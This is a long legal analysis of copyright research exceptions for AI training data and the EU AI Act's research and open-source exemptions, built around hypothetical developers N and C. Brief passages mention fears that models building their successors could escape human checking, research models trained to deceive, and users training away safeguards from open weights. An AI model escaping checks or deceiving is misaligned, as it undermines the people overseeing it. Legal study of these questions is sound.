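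Common Crawl, by contrast, distributes the contents of web pages, including their text. It is an American organisation and has to rely on fair use both to copy the pages and to distribute them. The claims about paywalled articles matter here because a free copy of an article that readers normally pay for can substitute for the original.

### When researchers hand over a model instead

C has to make its own copies if N gives it a list of links, but not if N gives it a trained model. Suppose N trains an image generator under the research exception, using pictures whose owners have opted out. N publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), and C builds a paid service on them without downloading any photographs. C then needs the photographer's permission only if the weights contain a copy of her picture or if its service produces one.

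The High Court in London found no copies of Getty's pictures in Stable Diffusion's weights (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). A week later, in November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics from simple requests.

The two rulings may be compatible, because the evidence about what the models had memorised differed. The U.S. Copyright Office also thinks the answer depends on the particular model and work. It quotes Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, which put Stable Diffusion's weights at 4 gigabytes and its training images at about 80,000 gigabytes. The model clearly cannot store all those images, but an image model asked for "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait in its training data, so its weights must have contained at least that one in some form.

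If a model has memorised a picture, the Office sees a strong argument that anyone who copies the weights also copies the picture, even if they had no part in training it. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a California judge let a similar claim proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model.

The photographer would therefore have to show that N's model memorised her picture in particular. If it didn't, C can benefit from thousands of pictures it could not lawfully have used itself, without receiving a copy of any of them. This is closer to laundering than anything C could do with N's dataset.

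N still could not use the exception just to make a product for C, and would lose it if C controlled N and got the model early. If C went back to the photographs to train an improved version, it would have to respect the opt-outs.

### The US Copyright Office on research that becomes commercial

American law gives the Copyright Office more room to consider the arrangement as a whole. In 2023 the Office asked for comments on how to treat datasets and models made for research and later adapted for commercial use, and on whether it matters if a company funds the research. Several rightsholder groups called this kind of reuse data laundering, but they disagreed about funding. The Copyright Alliance said that a company's money could be evidence of a commercial purpose, while the Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade body for picture licensing, thought it should make little difference because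 technology companies fund so much research.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in the pre-publication version of its report, released in May 2025, that whether a use is commercial should depend on the purpose of that specific use, not on the status of the organisation. One organisation may distribute a dataset, another may train on it, and a third may put the model into a product, so a court has to consider each act separately. The court should examine the financial relationships between the organisations to decide whether a transfer hides a commercial benefit.

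An exemption that depends on the type of use, not the type of organisation, can help companies as well as harm them. A company that trains a model to test a new technique, publishes a paper and does not commercialise the model may be making a non-commercial use. A nonprofit that sells subscriptions to a dataset is making a commercial use, whatever its charitable goals.

The Office also thinks courts must consider the overall use, because compiling a dataset is rarely anyone's final goal. If N chose the pictures to meet C's needs, a judge could reasonably consider C's plans when deciding what N's copying was for. That would be harder if N published a general dataset that C later happened to find useful. Stability AI's sponsorship of LAION falls somewhere between the two, so a judge would want to know what the company asked for in return.

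The report does not bind the courts. Meaghan Kent, a lawyer Moreno interviewed, wondered whether commercial use would remove the fair use defence from the company, from the institution that collected the data, or from both. She thought courts could disagree. The court in *Huckabee v. Bloomberg* may eventually answer the question for companies, but probably not for collectors, because EleutherAI, which compiled the dataset, is no longer a defendant.

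### What a company gains

Downloading a researcher's list of photographs does not give a company the legal right to copy them, so the charge of laundering is mostly wrong legally. But the company can gain a good deal from the researchers' work.

Companies save money by using datasets that researchers have already collected. LAION's volunteers selected their 5.8 billion image-text pairs from more than 50 billion images in Common Crawl. A company that starts from their list avoids most of that work, but so can its competitors. For this reason, Tinglong Dai, a business professor Moreno quotes, doubts that shared datasets will remain very valuable.

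Researchers may also be sued first. Kneschke sued LAION rather than the companies that had used its data. In the United States, however, claimants have mostly sued AI companies. Moreno found that many of these complaints mentioned Common Crawl or LAION without naming them as defendants. Baio's fear that researchers would shield companies from accountability has therefore come true only in part.

Companies' use of research datasets has a mixed effect on proof. A public dataset can help a claimant show that a company had access to her work. For example, Stability AI accepted from the start that LAION's dataset contained links to Getty's images, according to TechnoLlama.

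A picture's presence in a dataset does not prove that a company used the picture. *Make-A-Video* discarded image-text pairs when software put the probability of a watermark above 50%. A photographer whose agency watermarks its previews cannot tell whether her picture passed that filter. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, even free ones, to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary that names the dataset would not tell her whether her picture was used.

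Intent becomes harder to prove because the evidence is split between two organisations. N's files may show why its scientists chose certain pictures, and C's files may show what C expected from its sponsorship. The photographer might need both sets of files, perhaps from different countries, while a company that did everything itself would have all the relevant emails in one place.

### The open-science reply

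Many scientists would object to the word "laundering" because they publish data for anyone to use, including companies. The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 also makes publicly funded research data available for commercial reuse once researchers have placed it in a public repository.

Schuhmann and colleagues also argue that public datasets make power over AI less concentrated. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on 400 million image-text pairs that it kept private, and only a few institutions could build anything comparable. LAION gave everyone else a substitute. Outside researchers could inspect its data, and their criticism of offensive material in an earlier version led LAION to improve its labelling. A rule that kept businesses from using such datasets would hurt start-ups more than Google or Meta, which can afford to collect their own.

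Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, defends open access and doesn't think it matters much whether someone learns a fact from Wikipedia or from a chatbot trained on it. She worries that AI companies will drain the free projects they depend on by using the projects' labour and money without supporting them.

The open-science reply is convincing for what the researchers made themselves, such as their software, findings and matching of pictures with captions. It is much less convincing for the photographs. Wikipedia's editors chose to let others reuse their writing, but the photographer in the example refused. N has no right to give her pictures away, however useful they would be to the public. The Open Data Directive does not apply to material whose copyright belongs to others, and LAION claims to own only its metadata.

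N could make its dataset more useful to companies and fairer to her by recording opt-outs in a column next to the links. Researchers who qualify for the exception could ignore the column, and companies would know which pictures to leave out. N would have to keep the column up to date, since owners can change their minds after the dataset is published.

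## Where research ends under the EU AI Act

Copyright law governs how C obtains its training data, while the EU AI Act governs what C does with the models it trains. The Act has no equivalent of copyright law's "research organisation" category, so it can cover a university and exclude a company's laboratory. Whether it applies depends on what a model is for and whether its developer has begun to supply or use it.

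The Act distinguishes an AI system, which people can use, from the trained model inside it. A chatbot is a system, and the language model that writes its answers is usually a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. These duties begin when the system or model is placed on the market or when the system is put into service. Placing on the market means first making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, including the provider's own use.

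### Two exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model, and its output, from the Act if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and put it into service for that purpose alone. The exclusion covers finished tools that scientists already use, such as a university's program for analysing cancer images that plays no part in diagnosing patients.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before the developer places the result on the market or puts it into service, even if the developer had a product in mind from the start. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law also still applies, so C could not use Article 2(8) to answer the photographer's copyright claim.

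*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

Recital 25, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, explains how the Act's research exemptions fit together. Legislators wanted to respect the freedom of science, so they excluded AI systems made only for scientific research. They also wanted companies to be able to experiment, so the Act doesn't cover "product-oriented research" until the product is put into service or placed on the market. Any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act.

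The Act has additional research provisions for general-purpose models. Article 3(63) leaves a model out of the definition while its developer uses it for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing it on the market. Recital 97 repeats this, but only for models that have no other use. Recital 109 adds that people who develop or use models for scientific research should not have to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. These provisions overlap with the two main exemptions but do not match them exactly, which causes much of the difficulty over models that a lab keeps internal.

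### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changes two other paragraphs of Article 2 and adds a new one, none of them about research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Articles 2(6) and 2(8) or to the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service.

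The amendments do change the rules on real-world testing. Article 60, which lets developers test high-risk systems outside the laboratory under certain conditions, used to cover only a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, this framework began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendments also postponed the main duties for finished high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

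Researchers and companies had hoped for more explanation. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, mentions requests for clearer guidance on the research exemptions in its account of the Commission's plans for 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the requests particularly concern pre-clinical research and product development.

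### One purpose, twice

The scientific-use exemption covers a system only if it was both built and put into service for research. Meszaros and colleagues give medical examples. An image-analysis system that a university builds and uses only for research is exempt, but a system that a hospital's research unit builds to diagnose lung cancer and then uses in routine care is not.

If a university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research, the system is still not exempt, because the company did not build it for that purpose. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* likewise advises the university's staff that tools already on the market do not qualify.

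This may seem harsh on the university, but if use alone determined the exemption, C could sell its model to every university in Europe under a research-only licence and claim that the Act did not apply. The exemption therefore attaches to the tool, so using an ordinary commercial product for science doesn't exempt it.

Meszaros and colleagues find the reverse order harder. Suppose developers start building a melanoma detector for clinics but finish it as a research tool. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not cover it, because its developers did not build it solely for science. That result seems pointless, since nobody will ever use the detector on a patient. A sensible regulator would probably look at the developers' final purpose, though the text only weakly supports this.

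*Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) criticizes both exemptions for relying on an outdated split between commercial and non-commercial research. Neither exemption uses the words "commercial" or "non-commercial", and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) reports that some commentators would extend the scientific-use exemption to a company unit such as Google Health in certain circumstances. But the criticism is partly right because the word "sole" creates the same difficulty for companies here as it does in the UK's section 29A. A strict regulator could treat a company's hope of profit as another purpose.

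### A model that stays inside its developer

Suppose C finishes its stronger model in January and plans to sell access from July. Until then, its engineers use the model every day to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its next model. This is internal deployment, the use of a model or system only inside the organisation that developed it.

A lab's best model is often one that outsiders cannot use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Google DeepMind built a coding agent called AlphaEvolve on its Gemini models and used it to train those models more efficiently. Some researchers fear that models which build their successors could produce technology that people can no longer check or control. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic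 risks from internal use, while the AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name.

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act covers internal deployment unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. His simplest argument is that the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If C gives its engineers in Paris a coding assistant, C has supplied a system for its own use. The definition of an AI system is not limited to systems with outside customers.

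Pistillo offers three other arguments for the same conclusion. C is also a "deployer", the Act's term for any organisation in the EU that uses an AI system under its authority. If C ran the system in California and sent the results to Paris, the Act could apply because somebody in the EU was using the output. C might also have placed the system on the market, since EU guidance on product law defines commercial activity broadly, as supplying goods in a business-related context. Pistillo admits that this last reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave very little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

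On this view, the development-phase exemption does not help C, because it ends at the first deployment, even an internal one. C would have to rely on the scientific-use exemption, which Pistillo reads narrowly. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, so he infers that research aimed at a product does not qualify.

The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats the two differently. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up a manufacturing process, even in a full-size factory. Pistillo takes two criteria from this, the scale and purpose of the work.

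Applied to AI, these criteria would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive to study deception safely. They would also exempt models that scientists build to work out how neural networks compute their answers, and a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. They would not exempt a model that finds better ways to train C's next product or to use its chips more efficiently.

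### The replies to Pistillo

C could answer that research on AI is scientific research. Its engineers form hypotheses, run controlled experiments and sometimes publish the results, and machine learning is an academic discipline. The comparison with chemicals is rather weak. A tonne is a sensible limit for a substance that might leak, but the amount of computing an experiment uses does not show whether it is science. Pistillo himself mentions the Large Hadron Collider, which is enormous and has no product. He also accepts that purpose alone may not settle the question, since a new learning method may begin as theory and end up in the next commercial model.

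These points weaken the REACH comparison, but they don't bring C within Article 2(6). Even if everything C's engineers do is science, C built the stronger model to sell, so it did not build the model specifically for research, and research is not the model's sole purpose. The argument would better help a lab that trained a separate model only to do AI research and never offered it to customers. That lab would still have to explain why speeding up its next product was not also a purpose.

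C has a much better reply if it focuses on the model instead of the system. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) refers only to placing on the market, not to putting into service, so the phrase about a provider's "own use" does not apply. C sells nothing until July. It can add that it is using the model for development before placing it on the market, which is almost exactly what Article 3(63) excludes from its definition. That exclusion does not require the research to be scientific, so C can admit that it has a product in mind.

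A system can fall within the Act and still carry few duties. A coding assistant, for example, is not on the list of high-risk uses. The duties that address powerful models, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, come from the rules on general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for these models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If C is right about the model, the rules most relevant to a model that builds its successor would not apply while that model stays inside the lab.

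Pistillo answers with another part of recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A bare model is of little use to an engineer because it needs surrounding software, access to files and permission to use computers before it can write and run code. Those additions make it a system. The period "before" market placement would therefore end for the model when C's engineers start working with it in earnest. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a lab's weaker, specialised internal tools but not its most capable ones.

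One problem with this answer is that recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses that principle to discount recital 109, which is more generous to researchers than Article 2(6). C could use it to discount recital 97 too, and argue that a model no customer can reach is not on the market, even if the recital suggests otherwise.

The other problem is that, under recital 97, the duties for models also should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not "essential" to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this only in a footnote, but it may well decide the case. A model that sorts C's invoices is clearly not essential to what C sells. A model that writes much of the code and training data for C's next product looks essential, at least if C could not otherwise release that product in a similar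 form. C would say that its engineers could do the work themselves, but more slowly.

Pistillo is probably right about systems and has the slightly stronger argument about models that help to build a product. The Commission seems to favour his view, since its guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. EUbusiness reports that the Commission has had power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. But outsiders cannot see how C uses an unreleased model, so the Commission might not know that there is anything to investigate.

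The dispute matters less for a model that C will sell in July than for one it never sells. Once the Act covers a powerful model, the provider must deal with systemic risks over the model's whole life, including before release, so C would have to assess the stronger model during development anyway. C's reading of the Act would most benefit a lab that permanently kept its best model in-house and sold only weaker ones. Such a lab could gain even more by keeping the model and all use of its output outside the EU.

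### A loophole for companies or a trap for academics

Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, warned early, while the Act was still a proposal, that companies could exploit its treatment of research. *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar she gave, summarises her starting point, which is that the proposal failed to acknowledge that modern research involves many disciplines and many public and private bodies. She argued that the exemption therefore opened the way to regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a more lenient rule applies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for this kind of conduct, which defeats a law's purpose without breaking it, and begins its classification with ways of staying outside the Act's scope.

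Meszaros and colleagues describe a company that calls its work science while developing a model and later turns the model into a product. It is not clear that the company would gain much from the label, because the development-phase exemption already lets it work openly towards a product without complying, and the duties apply in full at launch either way. By then it would also need records of its design choices and training data, which it might struggle to reconstruct if it had ignored the Act for two years. Calling the work science is more useful once people have started to use the system, because only the scientific-use exemption can still apply then.

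The temptation is also strong just before launch, when a developer wants realistic tests without the conditions in Article 60. Meszaros and colleagues invented four ways of getting them:

- A Belgian company collects data and trains a model, then hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India.
- A developer claims to be testing in a simulation but keeps feeding live data into it.
- A company splits a diagnostic product into several systems and gets approval to test a harmless one on real patients, so that the undeclared ones benefit from the same data.
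- A device in a hospital room silently records consultations and sends them to a laboratory, where the developer tests its predictions.

They think these schemes would probably fail, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the developer is. That reasoning applies to the hospital device. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A tool that makes diagnoses from live consultations is arguably serving its intended purpose, even if no doctor sees the results. If the developer only wanted to check the microphone or the data connection, the work might still count as development.

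The answer is less convincing for the Indian trial, which affects nobody in the EU. The Belgian company might come under the Act if it used the predictions in Belgium, but the patients at risk would be in India.

Wernick and Meding make the opposite complaint, that the Act can apply to ordinary academic work. They point to a gap in Article 2(6), which exempts systems that researchers put into service but has no provision for placing them on the market. Machine learning researchers normally release their code and models with the paper, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and leading conferences encourage this. If uploading a model counts as placing it on the market, researchers who follow this practice may lose the exemption. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a later version of the argument, warns that publishing may "void" the exemptions.

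The consequences could be serious for a small university group. A model that assesses students or job applicants may be high-risk, and its provider would need a risk management system, detailed documentation and continuing maintenance. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million. Wernick and Meding also mention a study that used facial recognition to infer people's political orientation, as an example of research close to the practices the Act prohibits. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million.

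Article 2(6) exempts AI developed solely for scientific research from the whole regulation, including the list of prohibited practices. The claim that no research exception covers prohibited practices, so that even in-house research could break the law, therefore goes too far. The legislators knew how to keep the prohibitions in force within an exclusion, because they expressly did so for open-source systems in Article 2(12). A scientist who builds a prohibited kind of system solely to study it, and keeps it in the laboratory, should be safe from the AI Act, though not necessarily from data protection law.

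Their main argument is stronger, but it depends on treating an academic upload as a commercial activity. To the objection that it isn't one, they reply that the phrase has a broad meaning in EU product law and can cover even nonprofits. They would like the EU to confirm that researchers may publish. Until it does, they advise researchers to release models instead of complete systems, to state that the sole purpose is scientific research, and to make users agree to that. This advice is reasonable for a specialised model but helps less with a general-purpose one, because the Act regulates the model itself, and any company could copy the same disclaimer onto a product.

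Colonna could be right about companies and Wernick and Meding about academics, because the Act restricts what leaves the laboratory more than what stays in it. A company that keeps its work secret has a decent argument that it has placed nothing on the market, but a professor who publishes her work may no longer be able to argue this. In the Hamburg case, by contrast, publishing the dataset helped LAION qualify for its exemption.

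### C's stronger model from experiment to release

| Moment | What C does | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Trains several versions of the model and compares them in the lab | Outside, under the development-phase exemption |
| Internal use | Lets engineers in the EU use the best version to build its successor | The system is inside, and the model probably is too |
| Pilot | Lets an employer try a hiring tool built on the model with 200 real applicants | Inside, with special conditions for testing |
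| Release | Sells access to the model | Inside |

C can most easily claim the research exemption at the experiment stage, where it does not have to hide its commercial aims. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers all work before deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his memo, is more definite. It lists planning, the main training run and later refinement as activities that do not trigger the Act.

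It is harder to say when the experiment turns into internal use. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug may be testing the model or just fixing the bug. The Act refers to first use for the system's "intended purpose", which the provider sets in its own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An internal tool has no sales materials, so C could describe months of daily work as an extended test. A regulator would do better to ask whether C's engineers rely on the output. If they put the model's code into the next product, they are using the model, even if C calls the project a test.

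The pilot involves job applicants who never chose to work at an AI lab. Hiring is one of the listed high-risk uses, so C needs a testing plan, approval from the authorities and the applicants' informed consent, and can run the test only for a limited time. The testing rules already apply, but the EU has postponed most of the duties for selling a hiring tool until December 2027. Until then, C might face more conditions for testing the tool than for selling it. However, C could argue that the testing rules have nothing to apply to yet, because the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

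If C instead invited the public to try a general chatbot, Article 60 would not apply, because a general chatbot is not high-risk in itself. But C could hardly call a public trial laboratory work. Calling the chatbot a "research preview", as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, would do little for C under the Act, because a system that hundreds of thousands of people use for recipes and cover letters does not have science as its sole purpose.

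Once C releases the paid model, it can no longer argue that the research exemption covers it. This holds even if C's university customers use the model only for research, and C cannot claim the exemption for the research its own staff continue to do with the same model.

N's position differs because its dataset is neither a system nor a model, so the Act largely does not cover the activity the photographer complains about most. Suppose N's scientists also train a small image generator, solely to learn why such models memorise some pictures and not others. Using it in their own laboratory would be a very clear case for the scientific-use exemption. If they post it online with their paper, they may need to show that a charity's free upload is not a commercial activity.

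## Whether a free release is still a commercial act

N's scientists would post their image generator online for free, and C already gives away the weights of its first model. Being free does not exempt either release from the AI Act, because the Act's definitions of a provider (Article 3(3)) and of making a model available (Article 3(10)) cover both free and paid supply.

### When giving a model away is business

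The release must still be part of a commercial activity, a term the Act does not define. Wernick and Meding take the test from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product law. Whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies such products, what the products are like, who the supplier is and what the supplier intends. Nonprofits can meet the test, but a charity or hobbyist who supplies something only occasionally does not.

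C plainly meets the test because it is a company releasing a model to attract customers. N is harder to classify. If it posts one model with one paper, it looks like a charity that supplies products only occasionally. But if it releases a new model every few months and C's engineers build on each one, a regulator could reasonably call the releases business-related, even though N never earns anything from them.

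The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the first upload of a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. The Commission makes no exception there for universities or charities, though it adds that each case needs its own assessment. The provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, not the site that hosts the files. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them regularly, and in May 2026 the official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the July 2025 text.

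Many research models are too small to fall under the general-purpose rules. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had proposed a lower figure in a spring consultation. Its examples of models below the new figure came from academic groups and research nonprofits that had trained them only for research, and it thought them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This reasoning does not exempt a larger model from the same nonprofit.

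### What the open-source exemptions remove

A developer whose free release is commercial may still qualify for one of the Act's open-source exemptions. The exemption for AI systems, in Article 2(12), has little effect. It takes free and open-source systems out of the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the transparency rules for products such as chatbots and deepfake generators. But the Act imposes hardly any duties on systems outside those three categories. When it prepared the law, the European Commission estimated that such systems would make up 85% of all AI systems. A university that posts an open-source tool for grading students is not exempt under Article 2(12), because grading is a high-risk use.

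The exemption for general-purpose models has more effect. To qualify under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The table combines the duties listed in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

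| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
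| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

The two copyright duties still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. C therefore needs a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs even for a model it gives away. The photographer keeps all of the Act's copyright protections when C chooses an open licence.

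A model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the European Commission designates it. The provider of such a model gets no open-source exemption, because under *Recital 104* transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to avoid the Act's obligations. This seems right. The exemption rests on the idea that openness can replace some paperwork, but publishing a model does not reduce the harm people could do with it, and may increase it, because users can train away the safeguards. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but that would not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

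### What counts as payment

Recital 103 withholds the exemptions from AI components that a developer provides for a price or monetises in another way, such as through technical support or the use of personal data. It also says that posting a component in an open repository is not in itself monetisation, so an upload can place a model on the market without monetising it.

The European Commission has filled in the details. It regards these as monetisation:

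- dual licensing, where academics use the model for free and businesses, or users above a certain scale, have to pay;
- compulsory support, training or maintenance, or paid services without which the model would not work;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own site, if users have to pay or see paid advertisements.

A model also does not count as free if its provider collects personal data in return for access, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from them. If C requires people to give an email address to download the weights, and its sales team then writes to them, the model no longer counts as free.

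The Commission does not count optional extras as monetisation. A provider may sell support, plug-ins and "premium versions of the model with advanced features", as long as nobody has to buy them and the open model remains fully usable. The Commission also disregards monetisation in transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of business in EU law.

The allowance for premium versions is more generous than recital 103 seems to be. The recital mentions support and other services related to the component without distinguishing optional from compulsory ones. A competitor of C could argue that a free model with a paid upgrade is what legislators meant by monetising in another way. The Commission's reading is easier to defend in practice, because open-source companies have long relied on selling support for free software, and a strict reading would leave the exemption mainly to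 hobbyists and charities. But a recital is only an aid to interpretation, and the Court could read it either way.

### The cost of a research-only licence

The licence must grant all four rights in Article 53(2). According to the European Commission, access means that anyone interested can obtain the model for free, but the provider may verify users' identities if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The provider may require credit and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms. It may also impose proportionate bans on specific uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

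The Commission lists limits to "non-commercial or research-only use" among the terms that disqualify a licence from the open-source exemption. A developer who adds such a limit to keep its model out of commerce therefore loses the exemption.

Excluding models with non-commercial licences from the exemption makes some sense. The exemption rewards developers for what other people may do with the model, and recital 102 justifies it by the contribution that open models make to research, innovation and economic growth. A start-up gets little from a model it cannot use in a product. The Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition of open-source software also rules out licences that forbid business use. A non-commercial licence can also protect the developer's own business, as the terms for AlphaFold 3 may have done for Alphabet's drug company.

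The rule is awkward for academics, though, because following Wernick and Meding's advice to use research-only terms now has a definite disadvantage for general-purpose models. They published that advice in June 2025, a month before the Commission issued its guidelines.

Researchers who publish a general-purpose model have two possible defences, which call for different licences. They can argue that the Act does not apply, because they built the model solely for science or because uploading it is not a commercial activity. A research-only licence is good evidence for this argument. Or they can accept that the Act applies and rely on the open-source exemption, which requires them to allow commercial use. If the first argument succeeds, they have no duties under the Act, not even the duty to have a copyright policy. If it fails and their licence is restrictive, they have all the ordinary duties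 of a provider of general-purpose models. An open licence is therefore safer for researchers who are unsure whether the Act applies to them.

### Three licences

Meta released the first LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023, before the AI Act became law. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case who could have the weights. It intended them mainly for people in universities, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. About a week later somebody leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

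Meta trained the largest LLaMA, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, enough for the model to count as general-purpose under today's guidelines. Its licence would fail the test on use, and Meta's selection of applicants would probably fail the test on access. Meta would therefore have had to show that the release was not commercial. That would have been difficult for a listed company, and in *Kadrey* an American judge treated Meta's purpose as commercial even for Llama models it gave away.

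Meta's later Llama licences permit commercial use, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission lists thresholds of this kind among the disqualifying terms, so Meta can lose the exemption for the whole release because of a clause aimed at a handful of rivals.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the general-purpose rules began to apply. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. OpenAI published the weights but not the training data. In the announcement, it recommended its paid service to developers who wanted features such as image input and built-in tools. Under the guidelines, that recommendation would not count as monetisation.

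The amount of computing OpenAI used also matters, because the line for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the chip's top speed in a number format common in training, that comes to 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips never run at top speed for long, so the real figure is probably well under the line. But the European Commission also counts the computing a provider uses to generate unpublished synthetic training data, and outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI used for that.

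The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025, also under Apache 2.0, and published the training data and code as well as the weights. Ai2 describes the model as intended for research and education, but the licence allows businesses to use it. This combination is sensible because Ai2 can point to its stated purpose if a regulator asks whether the release was commercial, and to the licence if the regulator decides it was. The first argument is uncertain because Ai2 releases models regularly, and the Blue Guide treats regular supply as a sign of commercial activity.

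OpenAI and Ai2 would get the same relief, although Ai2 discloses far more. A novelist who suspects that Olmo 3 was trained on her book can search the training data for it. For gpt-oss-120b, she has only OpenAI's summary and whatever text she can get the model to reproduce.

### C's free model and its paid one

C gives away its first model partly to advertise its stronger, paid model. That motive helps to make the release commercial, so the Act applies. But the guidelines do not treat the free model as monetised, because nobody who downloads it has to buy the paid one. The release can therefore be commercial and still qualify for an exemption meant for models that nobody pays for.

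| How C releases the model | Open-source exemption under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, with a separate paid version | Yes |
| Apache 2.0, with paid support for those who want it | Yes |
| Free for universities, paid for businesses | No, because of dual licensing |
| Free for research, no commercial use at all | No, because of the licence |
| Free to use on C's website with paid advertisements, no download | No, because of monetisation and the unpublished weights |

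All five rows assume that the model has no systemic risk. Whether that is true may depend on how C built the paid version. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as one model. If C made the paid version by training the free one further, they are the same model on this view. C would have to document the paid version, which has no open licence, and much of that documentation would also describe the free one. If the extra training took the total above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission might conclude that the free version belongs to a model with systemic risk. The guidelines do not clearly exclude this, although it would be odd for a harmless download to acquire new duties because of a product its users never see.

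C might do better to let N release the free model. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose N trains an open model, and C uses a tenth as much compute to adapt it for customers, then sells the result on closed terms, as the open licence allows. N doesn't have to produce technical documentation because its licence is open, and C doesn't have to produce any for the model because N is its provider. C still has to follow any rules that apply to the chatbot it builds, but neither has to produce technical documentation for the model, even though it is commercially important.

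The Commission may have an answer, because the rule protects only modifiers who are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. A company that has a model developed for it and places it on the market is itself the provider. If C set the specifications and paid for the training, N starts to look like C's contractor. But N would have uploaded the model first, under its own name, and the guidelines do not specify how much influence from C would outweigh that.

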